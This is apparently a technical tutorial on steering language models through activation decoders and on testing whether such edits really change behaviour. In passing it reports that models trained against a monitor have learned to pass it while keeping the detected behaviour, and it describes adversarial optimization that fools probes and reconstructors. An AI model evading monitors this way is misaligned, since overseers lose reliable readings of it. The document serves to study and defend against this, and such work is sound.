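The wording of the question matters too, because g is the gradient of the answer to one particular question. Suppose a reworded question about the same dinner has the gradient (1, −1). The change of (0.4, 1.2) that took the first answer from 12% to 88% lowers the logit of the second by 0.8, so its probability falls from 12% to 6%. Li and colleagues warn that the choice of prompt can heavily influence what a decoder writes, but we can't tell from this general warning how often rewording alone would reverse a trained decoder's answer.

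### Weight changes that the upper layers ignore

Training the weights doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example with one MLP matrix, the update moves the activation on each prompt by some multiple c of g. This raises the decoder's logit by c‖g‖² and changes the behaviour's logit by c(g · w). The ratio of these changes is the same on every prompt, so adding more stimuli won't improve it.

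With a real decoder, g differs from prompt to prompt, which helps somewhat. Parts of g that only the decoder uses tend to cancel out if they vary between prompts, but they add up if they are always the same. A large and varied batch therefore protects against quirks specific to one prompt, but not against quirks the decoder shows on every prompt.

Updates to earlier matrices could make exploitation harder or easier, because they move the activation furthest in the directions that respond most to small weight changes. If the second number in the example responds a tenth as strongly as the first, the gradient step moves the activation along (1, 0.3) instead of (1, 3). When the decoder's logit has risen by 4, the behaviour's logit has risen by 4.2, and the target recommends a vegan dish 90% of the time. If the second number responded more strongly than the first, exploitation would get worse.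 It is an open question which case is closer to a real model.

The upper layers, which receive no gradient from the decoder's loss, may also fail to use the new activation or may undo the change, as they did in the Othello model. More generally, models trained against a monitor have sometimes learned to pass it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

A frozen decoder can also go out of date without any exploitation. Dingeto fitted probes to a model and then continued training the model on text. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed close to chance. A linear map (plus an offset) from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still there. A short LatentQA run with adapters probably changes the target model much less than this training did. Still, as the run gets longer, there is less reason to believe that the decoder's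 answer means what it meant at the start.

### Blind spots from fine-tuning

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* gives a reason to be careful about the obvious response, which is to refit the decoder on the changed model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hint at one secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without writing it. They then trained a separate Activation Oracle on each copy's activations.

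One would expect the oracle trained on the "moon" model to be especially good at finding "moon". It was especially bad at it. These are the results for copies that gave helpful hints and had been fine-tuned only on the word game:

| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different word | 71% |
| A copy with the same word | 35% |

With copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

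The oracles still encoded the word, since a linear probe could identify it from their layer 33 activations well above chance. Removing the fine-tuned weights from layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again. The oracles often gave a wrong word with confidence, so checking for low confidence would have missed many of these errors.

A plausible explanation is that traces of the secret word were present throughout the oracle's training while the correct answers were about other things, so the oracle learned to ignore the word. If so, refitting a decoder could cause the same problem. Weight training is meant to put the target model into its "recommend vegan food" state on every prompt, so that state would be present in all of the refitted decoder's training examples. The decoder might then learn to ignore the state and predict that the model will recommend meat when it already recommends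 vegan food. Any further training would then push a successful change too far.

The own-word result on the cooperative copies is large enough that anyone who refits a decoder should check the controlled concept separately. However, the experiment covers only one base model and five words, and it uses fine-tuning on a guessing game rather than training through a decoder.

### False claims that reconstruction hardly penalizes

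Editing an NLA's explanation avoids a gradient through the decoder but assumes that the explanation is about the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested that assumption on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second model changed single claims in the NLA's explanations of 40 conversations, for instance replacing a question about trademarks with one about copyright. The reconstructor turned each version into a vector, and Denamganaï measured the angle between that vector and the real activation.

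| Text given to the reconstructor | Increase in the angle to the real activation |
|---|---|
| Explanation with one false claim | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim still true | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86° |

So the reconstructor penalized a reworded true explanation about 30 times as much as a false one that kept the original wording. In direct comparisons, the original explanation beat explanations of other conversations all 320 times. It beat versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance). Denamganaï calls this identification without discrimination, meaning that an explanation shows which activation it belongs to but is a poor guide to which claims about that activation are true.

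The penalty is tiny because changing one word moves the reconstruction almost at a right angle to its existing error, which hardly changes its distance from the real activation. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and the word change moves it by about 1.6 degrees. If the right angle were exact, the cosine of the new error angle would be cos 22° × cos 1.6° = 0.9268, which is an angle of 22.06 degrees.

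The steering vector is the difference between the two reconstructions, so the sideways step matters more for steering than the penalty does, and an edit with a small penalty can still be useful. But for vectors of length 1, a movement of 1.6 degrees is a difference of only 0.028. The usual scaling multiplies that difference, including any errors in it, by about 36. This should be less of a problem for edits that change many words, like the one from rabbit to mouse.

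An engineer also can't be sure that the decoder's original claim was true. Changing "steak" to "lentils" could produce a vector that leads to lentils even if the activation never contained a plan for steak. Denamganaï's draft tests only one NLA, and only on claims that can be checked against the conversation. Results might be better or worse for claims about what a model plans.

Dingeto audited another released NLA for a Qwen2.5-7B model in a similar way and found that reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the same kind of test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In small synthetic models, where the truth was known exactly, Dingeto also found private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on, in all five standard training runs. Such codes seem to be less of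 a problem in the NLA that Denamganaï tested, because a rewrite by an outside model usually moved the reconstruction by only about 2% of the distance to another conversation's explanation.

### The same problem in other systems

Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make the classifier confidently name the wrong object. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the gradient gives the direction to move each one, so the effects add up. The same arithmetic applies to activations. Suppose the gradient of the decoder's logit has a size of 0.1 for each of the 2,048 numbers in an activation. Moving every number by 0.02 in the direction that raises the logit increases it by 2,048 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 4.1, which raises the decoder's probability from 12% to 89%. Moving each number by 0.02 in a random direction typically changes the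 logit by only about 0.09. A decoder whose answers barely change under random noise can therefore still be very easy to exploit through optimization.

*Classifier guidance* shows that gradients from a second model can work well under the right conditions. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and guidance adds a classifier's gradient at each step to steer the picture towards, say, a dog. The diffusion model's own updates keep moving the picture back towards realistic images. Engineers also train the classifier on noisy pictures like those it will receive during generation. Very strong guidance still reduces variety and can distort the result. Optimizing an activation through a decoder has no comparable correction towards ordinary activations unless the engineer adds one.

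*Reward-model overoptimization* is an even closer parallel, because it also involves a learned model used as a proxy for what people want. When engineers train a language model to score well on a reward model, the real quality of its replies tends to improve at first and then decline, while the score keeps rising. The two-number example behaves the same way if unusual activations do some damage. Suppose this damage lowers the behaviour's logit by 0.2 times the square of the second number, which starts at zero. When the decoder reaches 88%, the target's probability of recommending a vegan dish has risen from 12% to 18%. It peaks at 19% soon afterwards. When the change reaches (1, 3), the decoder is at 99.97% and the target's probability has fallen to 14%. Making the change 50% larger brings that probability below 5%.

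In a measured case close to activation decoders, Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaces a true word in an NLA's explanation with a false one. The adversary tries different replacements and keeps the one with the best reconstruction score. This selection removed about 87% of the penalty for the false word. The adversary optimized against a reconstructor, not a LatentQA decoder, and it could only choose words, without using a gradient. The lack of a gradient makes the result more worrying, if anything, because a gradient gives an optimizer much more freedom.

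### What successful steering shows

Pan and colleagues' argument from successful steering goes roughly like this:

1. Training changed the target only to make the decoder give the wanted answer.
2. The target's behaviour then changed in the wanted way.
3. A decoder whose answer had nothing to do with the concept would not have provided a gradient that does this.
4. So the decoder reads the concept more or less correctly.

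The first premise is true by construction. The second is an empirical claim, for which the CrowS-Pairs results are the best support.

The third premise is quite strong. An unrelated direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have about 1/64 of the largest possible effect, and would be as likely to push the behaviour the wrong way as the right way. Reliably pushing it the right way is therefore good evidence that g · w is positive and not negligible for that question on those prompts.

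The conclusion goes further than that. For one thing, steering can succeed despite poor overlap if the optimizer makes a large enough change. In the first table, a change of length 1.26 along w brought the behaviour to 63%. A change of length 4 along g also brings it to 63%, if the target's upper layers still work normally after a change that large. An engineer who checked only the dinner would call this a success and might think the decoder is more accurate than it is.

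Steering also doesn't test b, the part of the answer that ignores the activation. With a sufficiently unfavourable b, a decoder would predict meat for every ordinary activation, including those of an assistant about to suggest lentils. Its gradient could still point in exactly the right direction, in which case it would steer well despite reading activations badly. In AxBench, by contrast, the linear probe detected concepts very well but was almost useless as a steering vector.

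It can also be unclear what caused a change in behaviour. A gradient meant to make the model "promote veganism" might instead make it more health-conscious, which would also lead to more vegan suggestions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a similar objection to the experiment in which editing an explanation changed Claude's choice between odd and even numbers. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the edited state influences the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

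Finally, success with one concept is weak evidence of success with another. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes a model that held two secret words at once, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" model showed the reverse pattern.

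## Testing whether the model itself has changed

After an optimizer has been run against a decoder, the decoder's answer is not enough to establish whether the assistant's dinner suggestions have changed. The engineer needs other evidence, starting with the assistant's replies. Tracing a change through the model's layers is of little use if a random vector would have had the same effect on those replies.

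### A behavioural measure fixed in advance

For the dinner request, the engineer could set aside 200 requests not used in the optimization and count the replies whose main dish is vegan. A person or a model counts them from the text alone, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote each reply. The engineer decides the rules beforehand, such as whether a salad with feta counts, so as not to be tempted to pick whichever measure happened to change.

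The unedited model answers the same requests as a baseline. It also answers them with a plain instruction to recommend vegan food, which shows how far the behaviour can move. With 200 replies, a share of around 40% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a difference between 40% and 44% is weak evidence of a real change.

Measurements inside the model cannot replace this count. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how far apart the activations of positive and negative examples were for 50 behaviours, and found no meaningful relationship between this separation and how well the resulting vectors steered. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar finding about readers, in which several techniques, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour.

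### Random vectors, random targets and the opposite edit

The first control is to draw 20 random vectors, scale each to the length of the edit, and add them at the same layer and tokens. An edit no better than random would beat all 20 with probability 1/21, or about 5%.

A fully random direction is a weak control. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, found little or no effect in five of six models when two random directions defined the plane. A fairer control resembles the real edit. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) drew control vectors for its probes from a normal distribution with the same statistics as the trained probe. For an edit, one could take the difference between the activations of two ordinary prompts and scale it to the edit's length.

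The engineer should also repeat the optimization with an unrelated target, such as "a dish that takes under twenty minutes". The resulting edit also comes through the decoder, so it includes any effect the decoder's gradient has on the target model regardless of the question. Chen and colleagues used a simple control of this kind, an edit with randomly chosen activations. For weight training, the control is a second adapter, trained on the unrelated target and scaled until it moves the activations as far as the first.

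The next test is to subtract v, which should produce fewer vegan dishes if adding it produces more. If both edits produce more, they are probably just disrupting the model. This test needs requests for which the assistant already suggests a vegan dish about half the time, because a share of 5% has little room to fall. Optimizing for "a meat dish" is a separate test, since opposite wordings don't always give opposite vectors, as Vitenko found.

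### Behaviour and decoder answer on one chart

The engineer then repeats the measurements at several strengths and plots the share of vegan dishes, the decoder's probability, the random controls and the share of garbled replies on one graph. If the edit succeeded, the vegan share rises along with the decoder's probability, though perhaps starting at a slightly higher strength. In decoder exploitation, only the decoder's probability rises, and the vegan share stays within the range of the random controls.

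A good edit can look useless if it is tested at only one strength, because even good edits stop working at high strengths. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that the effect of steering levels off as strength increases, while perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model) and repetition get sharply worse beyond a certain point. *Why Steering Works* (2026) calls this "validity decay" and assumes that it grows as activations move further off-distribution.

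Activation Oracles need extra care here because they receive only the direction of an activation. If v is at a right angle to h and the strength α is measured in multiples of h's length, the edited activation makes an angle of arctan α with the original, which is 45° at α = 1, 63° at α = 2 and 76° at α = 4. From α = 2 to α = 4, the oracle's input turns by only 13°, while the activation in the target model becomes nearly twice as long. A flat oracle curve in that range therefore doesn't mean the target has stopped responding.

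### Readers that took no part in the optimization

If the behaviour has changed, a second reader can help to show what the edit did; if not, it can help to distinguish exploitation from a change that the upper layers ignore. A linear probe needs little compute and can be trained on unedited activations with and without an instruction to recommend vegan food, but it may only detect keywords. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that on most datasets of harmful requests, a classifier that sees only the text does almost as well as a probe. The probe therefore has to beat such a classifier on prompts whose words don't reveal the answer.

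One reader for weight changes needs no training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* subtracts the base model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts and passes the difference through the model's output layer, which ranks the words in its vocabulary. The secret word ranked high when the model gave helpful hints, but in some refusals and off-topic replies it ranked about as low as chance. For the dinner request, one would look for words like "lentil" and "tofu".

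Researchers can also check whether the edit changed the assistant's plan or its record of the request. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the decoder into two models. One reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and the other answers questions from that text alone. If the reconstruction now contains a request for vegan food, the edit has probably changed the record of the request. On short texts and activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this system scored 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an Activation Oracle. However, 28% of its reconstructions were highly repetitive.

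An NLA can also serve as a second reader, but no single sentence in its explanations is reliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* checked four released NLAs and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of their claims. Still, a judge given only the explanations identified properties of the source, such as its topic or tense, 79–86% of the time. So it makes sense to generate several explanations before and after the edit and look for consistent differences.

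Every decoder should first pass a test on activations whose meaning the engineer knows, such as those produced by an explicit instruction. *Building better activation oracles* lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of current oracles, and its test suite, AObench, may help engineers choose one.

Rewording the question is an easier check. The engineer might ask the original decoder the dinner question in ten ways, including a reversed version ("Will the dish contain meat?"), and also ask a question whose answer shouldn't change, such as which language the assistant will use. If the vegan answer appears only with the original wording, the optimizer has probably exploited that wording.

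The last of these checks follows the change up through the model. At each layer ℓ above the edit, let Δ_ℓ be the difference between the edited and unedited activations, and d_ℓ the difference that an explicit instruction makes at the same token. Then

ρ_ℓ = (Δ_ℓ · d_ℓ) / ‖d_ℓ‖²

is 1 if the edit moves the activation as far along the instruction's direction as the instruction does, and 0 if it doesn't move it that way at all. A ρ that falls from layer to layer suggests that the model is undoing the edit, as the Othello model did. But an edit could work by a different route from the instruction's, so a low ρ alone doesn't prove failure.

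Decoder descriptions of later layers are harder to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing added concept vectors at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and used an NLA trained on layer 24 to describe the resulting activations. The NLA named the concept more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24. The concept may have faded by layer 24, or the intervening layers may have turned it into something the NLA described differently.

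### Confidence and calibration

A decoder usually answers even when it can't read the property, so it matters how well its confidence predicts whether it is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested this on models that each had one of 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. It compared free-form answers with *forced choice*, which computes the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words and picks the highest. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

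| Oracle for | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUROC of forced choice | AUROC of a self-rating from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.940 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.922 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.959 | 0.531 |

The self-ratings were useless. Gemma-2-9B's oracle gave "100" almost every time. Forced choice did much better, partly because most wrong free answers were generic words like "secret" or "password", which were not among the 20 candidates and took probability away from them. For the dinner request, the engineer should compare the probabilities of "a vegan dish", "a meat dish", "a fish dish" and so on, instead of asking the decoder to rate its confidence.

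Without a list of candidates, the engineer can sample 20 answers and use the share that agree as the confidence score. At the standard sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), this confidence score had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a better temperature for each oracle. Accuracy also depends on the layer the activations come from. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 41% of the time with a layer three quarters of the way up the model, but only 6% of the time with the middle layer.

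All these figures come from unoptimized activations. They can help interpret a second decoder's output, with some caution about off-distribution activations, but they don't apply to the decoder that guided the edit, whose probability is high because the optimizer made it high.

### Side effects

Random controls show whether an edit does more than disturb the model, but they don't reveal its side effects. The first thing to check is fluency. The unedited model can compute the perplexity of the edited model's replies, but repetitive text can have a low perplexity, so someone should also read a sample. Testing the edited model on facts it knew before the edit reveals damage to its knowledge, and a general benchmark such as MMLU covers more subjects.

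The side effect most specific to this kind of control is over-application, where the model applies the change to prompts it wasn't meant for. A test for it should include a request for a beef stew recipe, a question about how long pork keeps, and some prompts that have nothing to do with food. General measures miss this side effect, because an assistant that replaces every beef stew with a lentil one could still have normal perplexity on Wikipedia and a normal MMLU score.

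### Why the training decoder can't be the judge

Suppose that on ordinary activations, the decoder predicts a vegan dish in 90% of cases where the assistant then recommends one and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. If the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant will recommend one, the prediction raises that estimate to 79%. But suppose an optimizer runs until the decoder predicts a vegan dish. The decoder will then make that prediction whether or not the behaviour has changed, so the prediction is not evidence of a change and the engineer's estimate should stay at 30%. This is true even if the decoder is still as accurate on ordinary activations as it was before.

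In an extreme example, one of the linear readouts that Dingeto trained was supposed to keep 512 words readable. Its low training loss alone would have suggested success, but a newly trained probe could read none of the words. Almost every word is absent from any given passage, so the readout scored well by always predicting "absent".

The loss of information can also be small. Wehner and Fritz trained a model to be less toxic, then compared three kinds of probe: those used in the training, held-out probes trained earlier, and new probes trained afterwards. With ordinary fine-tuning, the training probes had an AUROC of 0.974. Adding the probes' gradient to training lowered this to between 0.942 and 0.958, while new probes still reached 0.957 to 0.973. When probes were used only to rank replies, even the training probes stayed at 0.977 or above. These are again single runs, but the three-way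 comparison would work equally well with decoders.

### Prevention and its costs

Limiting the size of the edit takes almost no compute. Two ways to do this are to restore the activation's original length after each step or, as in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, to keep its component along v within a fixed range. A limit that is too tight also blocks edits that would have worked. The edit's direction matters too. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lies along directions in which small changes damage the model's behaviour, and that removing this part makes the vector more robust. Finding those directions requires measuring how sharply a behavioural loss curves as the vector changes, so this method needs a behavioural measure too.

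Penalizing drift on ordinary text, as Chen and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles, requires extra passes through the model at every step. The penalty protects only the kinds of text it includes, so the engineer should add ordinary requests for meat dishes to prevent over-application.

Using several decoders makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. Suppose each decoder's gradient has a shared useful part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, with the private parts at right angles. Averaging k gradients leaves the useful part unchanged but shrinks the private part to 3/√k. The cosine between the average and the useful direction is 0.32 for one decoder, 0.55 for four and 0.73 for ten. Real decoders would gain less, because decoders trained on the same data from the same base model probably share many quirks. Each extra decoder also adds compute. Wehner and Fritz found little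 benefit for behaviour. The share of toxic replies was 35% whether they trained against one probe or ten.

A decoder kept only for evaluation requires a second training run, ideally on different data. Keeping it only for evaluation also takes discipline, because an engineer who tries 50 edits and keeps the one that scores best with this decoder is optimizing against it too.

Early stopping on behaviour means choosing among saved versions of the model by their replies. It is slow, and it overstates how good the chosen version is. If ten versions are equally good and each score has an independent error of 4 points, the highest score will on average be about 6 points too high. The final score should therefore come from new requests.

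### Models of normal activations

A more ambitious form of prevention is to learn what ordinary activations look like and move edited ones back towards them. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, did this with a diffusion model that generates activations instead of pictures. They call it a generative latent prior (GLP), and trained it on a billion activations from ordinary web text. Correcting an edited activation takes four steps:

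1. Rescale each number so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary text. Call the result z.
2. Mix in random noise ε to get z_t = (1 − t)z + tε, with t = 0.5.
3. Let the GLP remove the noise in 20 small steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and put the activation back into the target model.

The noise hides fine details of the edit, and the GLP replaces them with ones typical of normal activations. A larger t lets the GLP correct more of the activation but preserves less of the edit.

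A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why this could remove some decoder exploitation. Suppose ordinary activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation s along some direction, after the rescaling, and the GLP is perfect. At t = 0.5, the fraction of an edit along that direction that survives is, on average,

s / √(1 + s²)

A number with s = 2 keeps 89% of its change, and one with s = 0.1 keeps only 10%. In the two-number example from the previous section, the change (0.4, 1.2) took the decoder to 88% but the behaviour only to 23%. If the first number has s = 2 and the second has s = 0.1, the corrected change is (0.36, 0.12), which takes both the decoder and the behaviour to 22%. The correction removes the decoder's overestimate and barely reduces the effect on behaviour.

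The GLP would not remove an exploit that stays within the normal range. For example, the decoder may respond to something that varies a lot on ordinary text but that the target never uses.

The measurements so far concern damage to the text. When Luo and colleagues added noise to every activation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and denoised it with the GLP, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.051. Replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.198. On the chat version of the model, which the GLP had not seen in training, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222.

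They also applied the correction to steering vectors for three personality traits, which made the traits stronger at the same fluency. In their examples for an "evil" persona, a corrected edit at strength 3 and an uncorrected one at strength 2 both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The gains were largest for strong edits, where the vector was at least as long as the average activation.

Luo and colleagues trained each GLP on a single A100 processor, and the longest run took 5.6 days. The GLP for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3.4 billion parameters and must run 20 times for each edited token. It processes each token separately and, in the main experiments, covers only one layer. The researchers suggest that a high GLP loss might flag unusual activations, which would be useful for detecting exploitation, but they didn't test this. They also didn't use a GLP to correct edits made through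 a decoder's gradient.

Other methods keep activations within their normal range from the start. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a model's activations on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and steers by moving the activations along it. The model's answers then shift smoothly from one day to the next, whereas straight-line steering produces behaviour far from the model's usual pattern. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a generative model of activations that takes a written description of the wanted behaviour, so it could replace the decoder's gradient. Its edits would still need the same behavioural tests.

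### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder confident, behaviour flat | Decoder exploitation, or upper layers that ignore or undo the edit | Use a second reader on the same activation, then compute ρ at later layers |
| Behaviour changes equally with random vectors | The edit is large enough to disrupt the model | Lower the strength and repeat both |
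| Adding and subtracting the vector have the same effect | Disruption, or a floor or ceiling in the behaviour | Check fluency, then use requests with a baseline near 50% |
| Behaviour changes, decoder's answer doesn't | A blind spot, or a decoder that ignores the activation | Use forced choice on activations from an explicit instruction |
| Behaviour changes, second reader disagrees | The second reader can't read this property or this layer | Test it on activations with a known meaning |
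| The answer reverses when the question changes | The optimizer has exploited one wording | Optimize over several questions and test on new ones |
| Behaviour rises and then falls as strength grows | The activation has moved off-distribution | Return to the best strength, or correct the edit with a GLP |
| Frozen decoder fails late in weight training, new probe succeeds | The model's activations have drifted | Refit the decoder and check the controlled concept separately |
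| The property appears in unrelated replies | The stimuli were too broad | Add unrelated prompts to the drift penalty |

### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer optimizes one steering vector through a decoder so that an assistant will recommend vegan dishes. A second decoder, trained on different data, answers forced-choice questions and was right on 88% of activations with a known meaning. The engineer tests 200 new dinner requests at each steering strength, where a strength of 1 means the vector is as long as the activation.

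| Strength | Training decoder: "vegan" | Second decoder: "vegan" | Vegan dishes in replies | Range for 20 random vectors | Garbled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 14% | 12% | – | 1% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 19% | 15% | 9–15% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 31% | 27% | 8–16% | 2% |
| 1 | 99% | 44% | 41% | 8–19% | 4% |
| 2 | 99% | 52% | 22% | 10–25% | 38% |

At strength 0.25, the training decoder is already fairly confident, but the rise in the share of vegan dishes from 12% to 15% is smaller than its standard error of 3.4 points. Stopping there would have changed little except the decoder's answer. At strength 1, the share is 41%, far higher than with any of the 20 random vectors. At strength 2, the assistant is breaking down, but neither decoder shows this.

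The other controls at strength 1 also look good. An edit of the same size for "a dish that takes under twenty minutes" gives 14% vegan dishes. On requests that give 50% vegan dishes at baseline, adding the vector raises the share to 74% and subtracting it lowers it to 31%. The value of ρ falls from 0.9 just above the edit to 0.4 eight layers later, so the upper layers seem to undo part of the change. Correcting the edit with a GLP lowers the training decoder's probability from 99% to 57% but leaves 38% of dishes vegan. Much of that decoder's confidence therefore came from an off-distribution part of the edit that had little effect on whether the dishes were vegan.

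As a side effect, 26% of users who ask for a beef stew recipe now get a vegan one, compared with 1% before, though the model still gets 489 of 500 known facts right. An instruction to suggest vegan food unless the user names a dish produces vegan suggestions 91% of the time and changes only 3% of the stew recipes.

The edit did change the model, but by much less than the training decoder indicated, and it isn't fit for use. The engineer should use the instruction instead. If the behaviour has to work without one, the engineer should next try including requests for meat dishes in the drift penalty and choosing its strength based on the model's replies.
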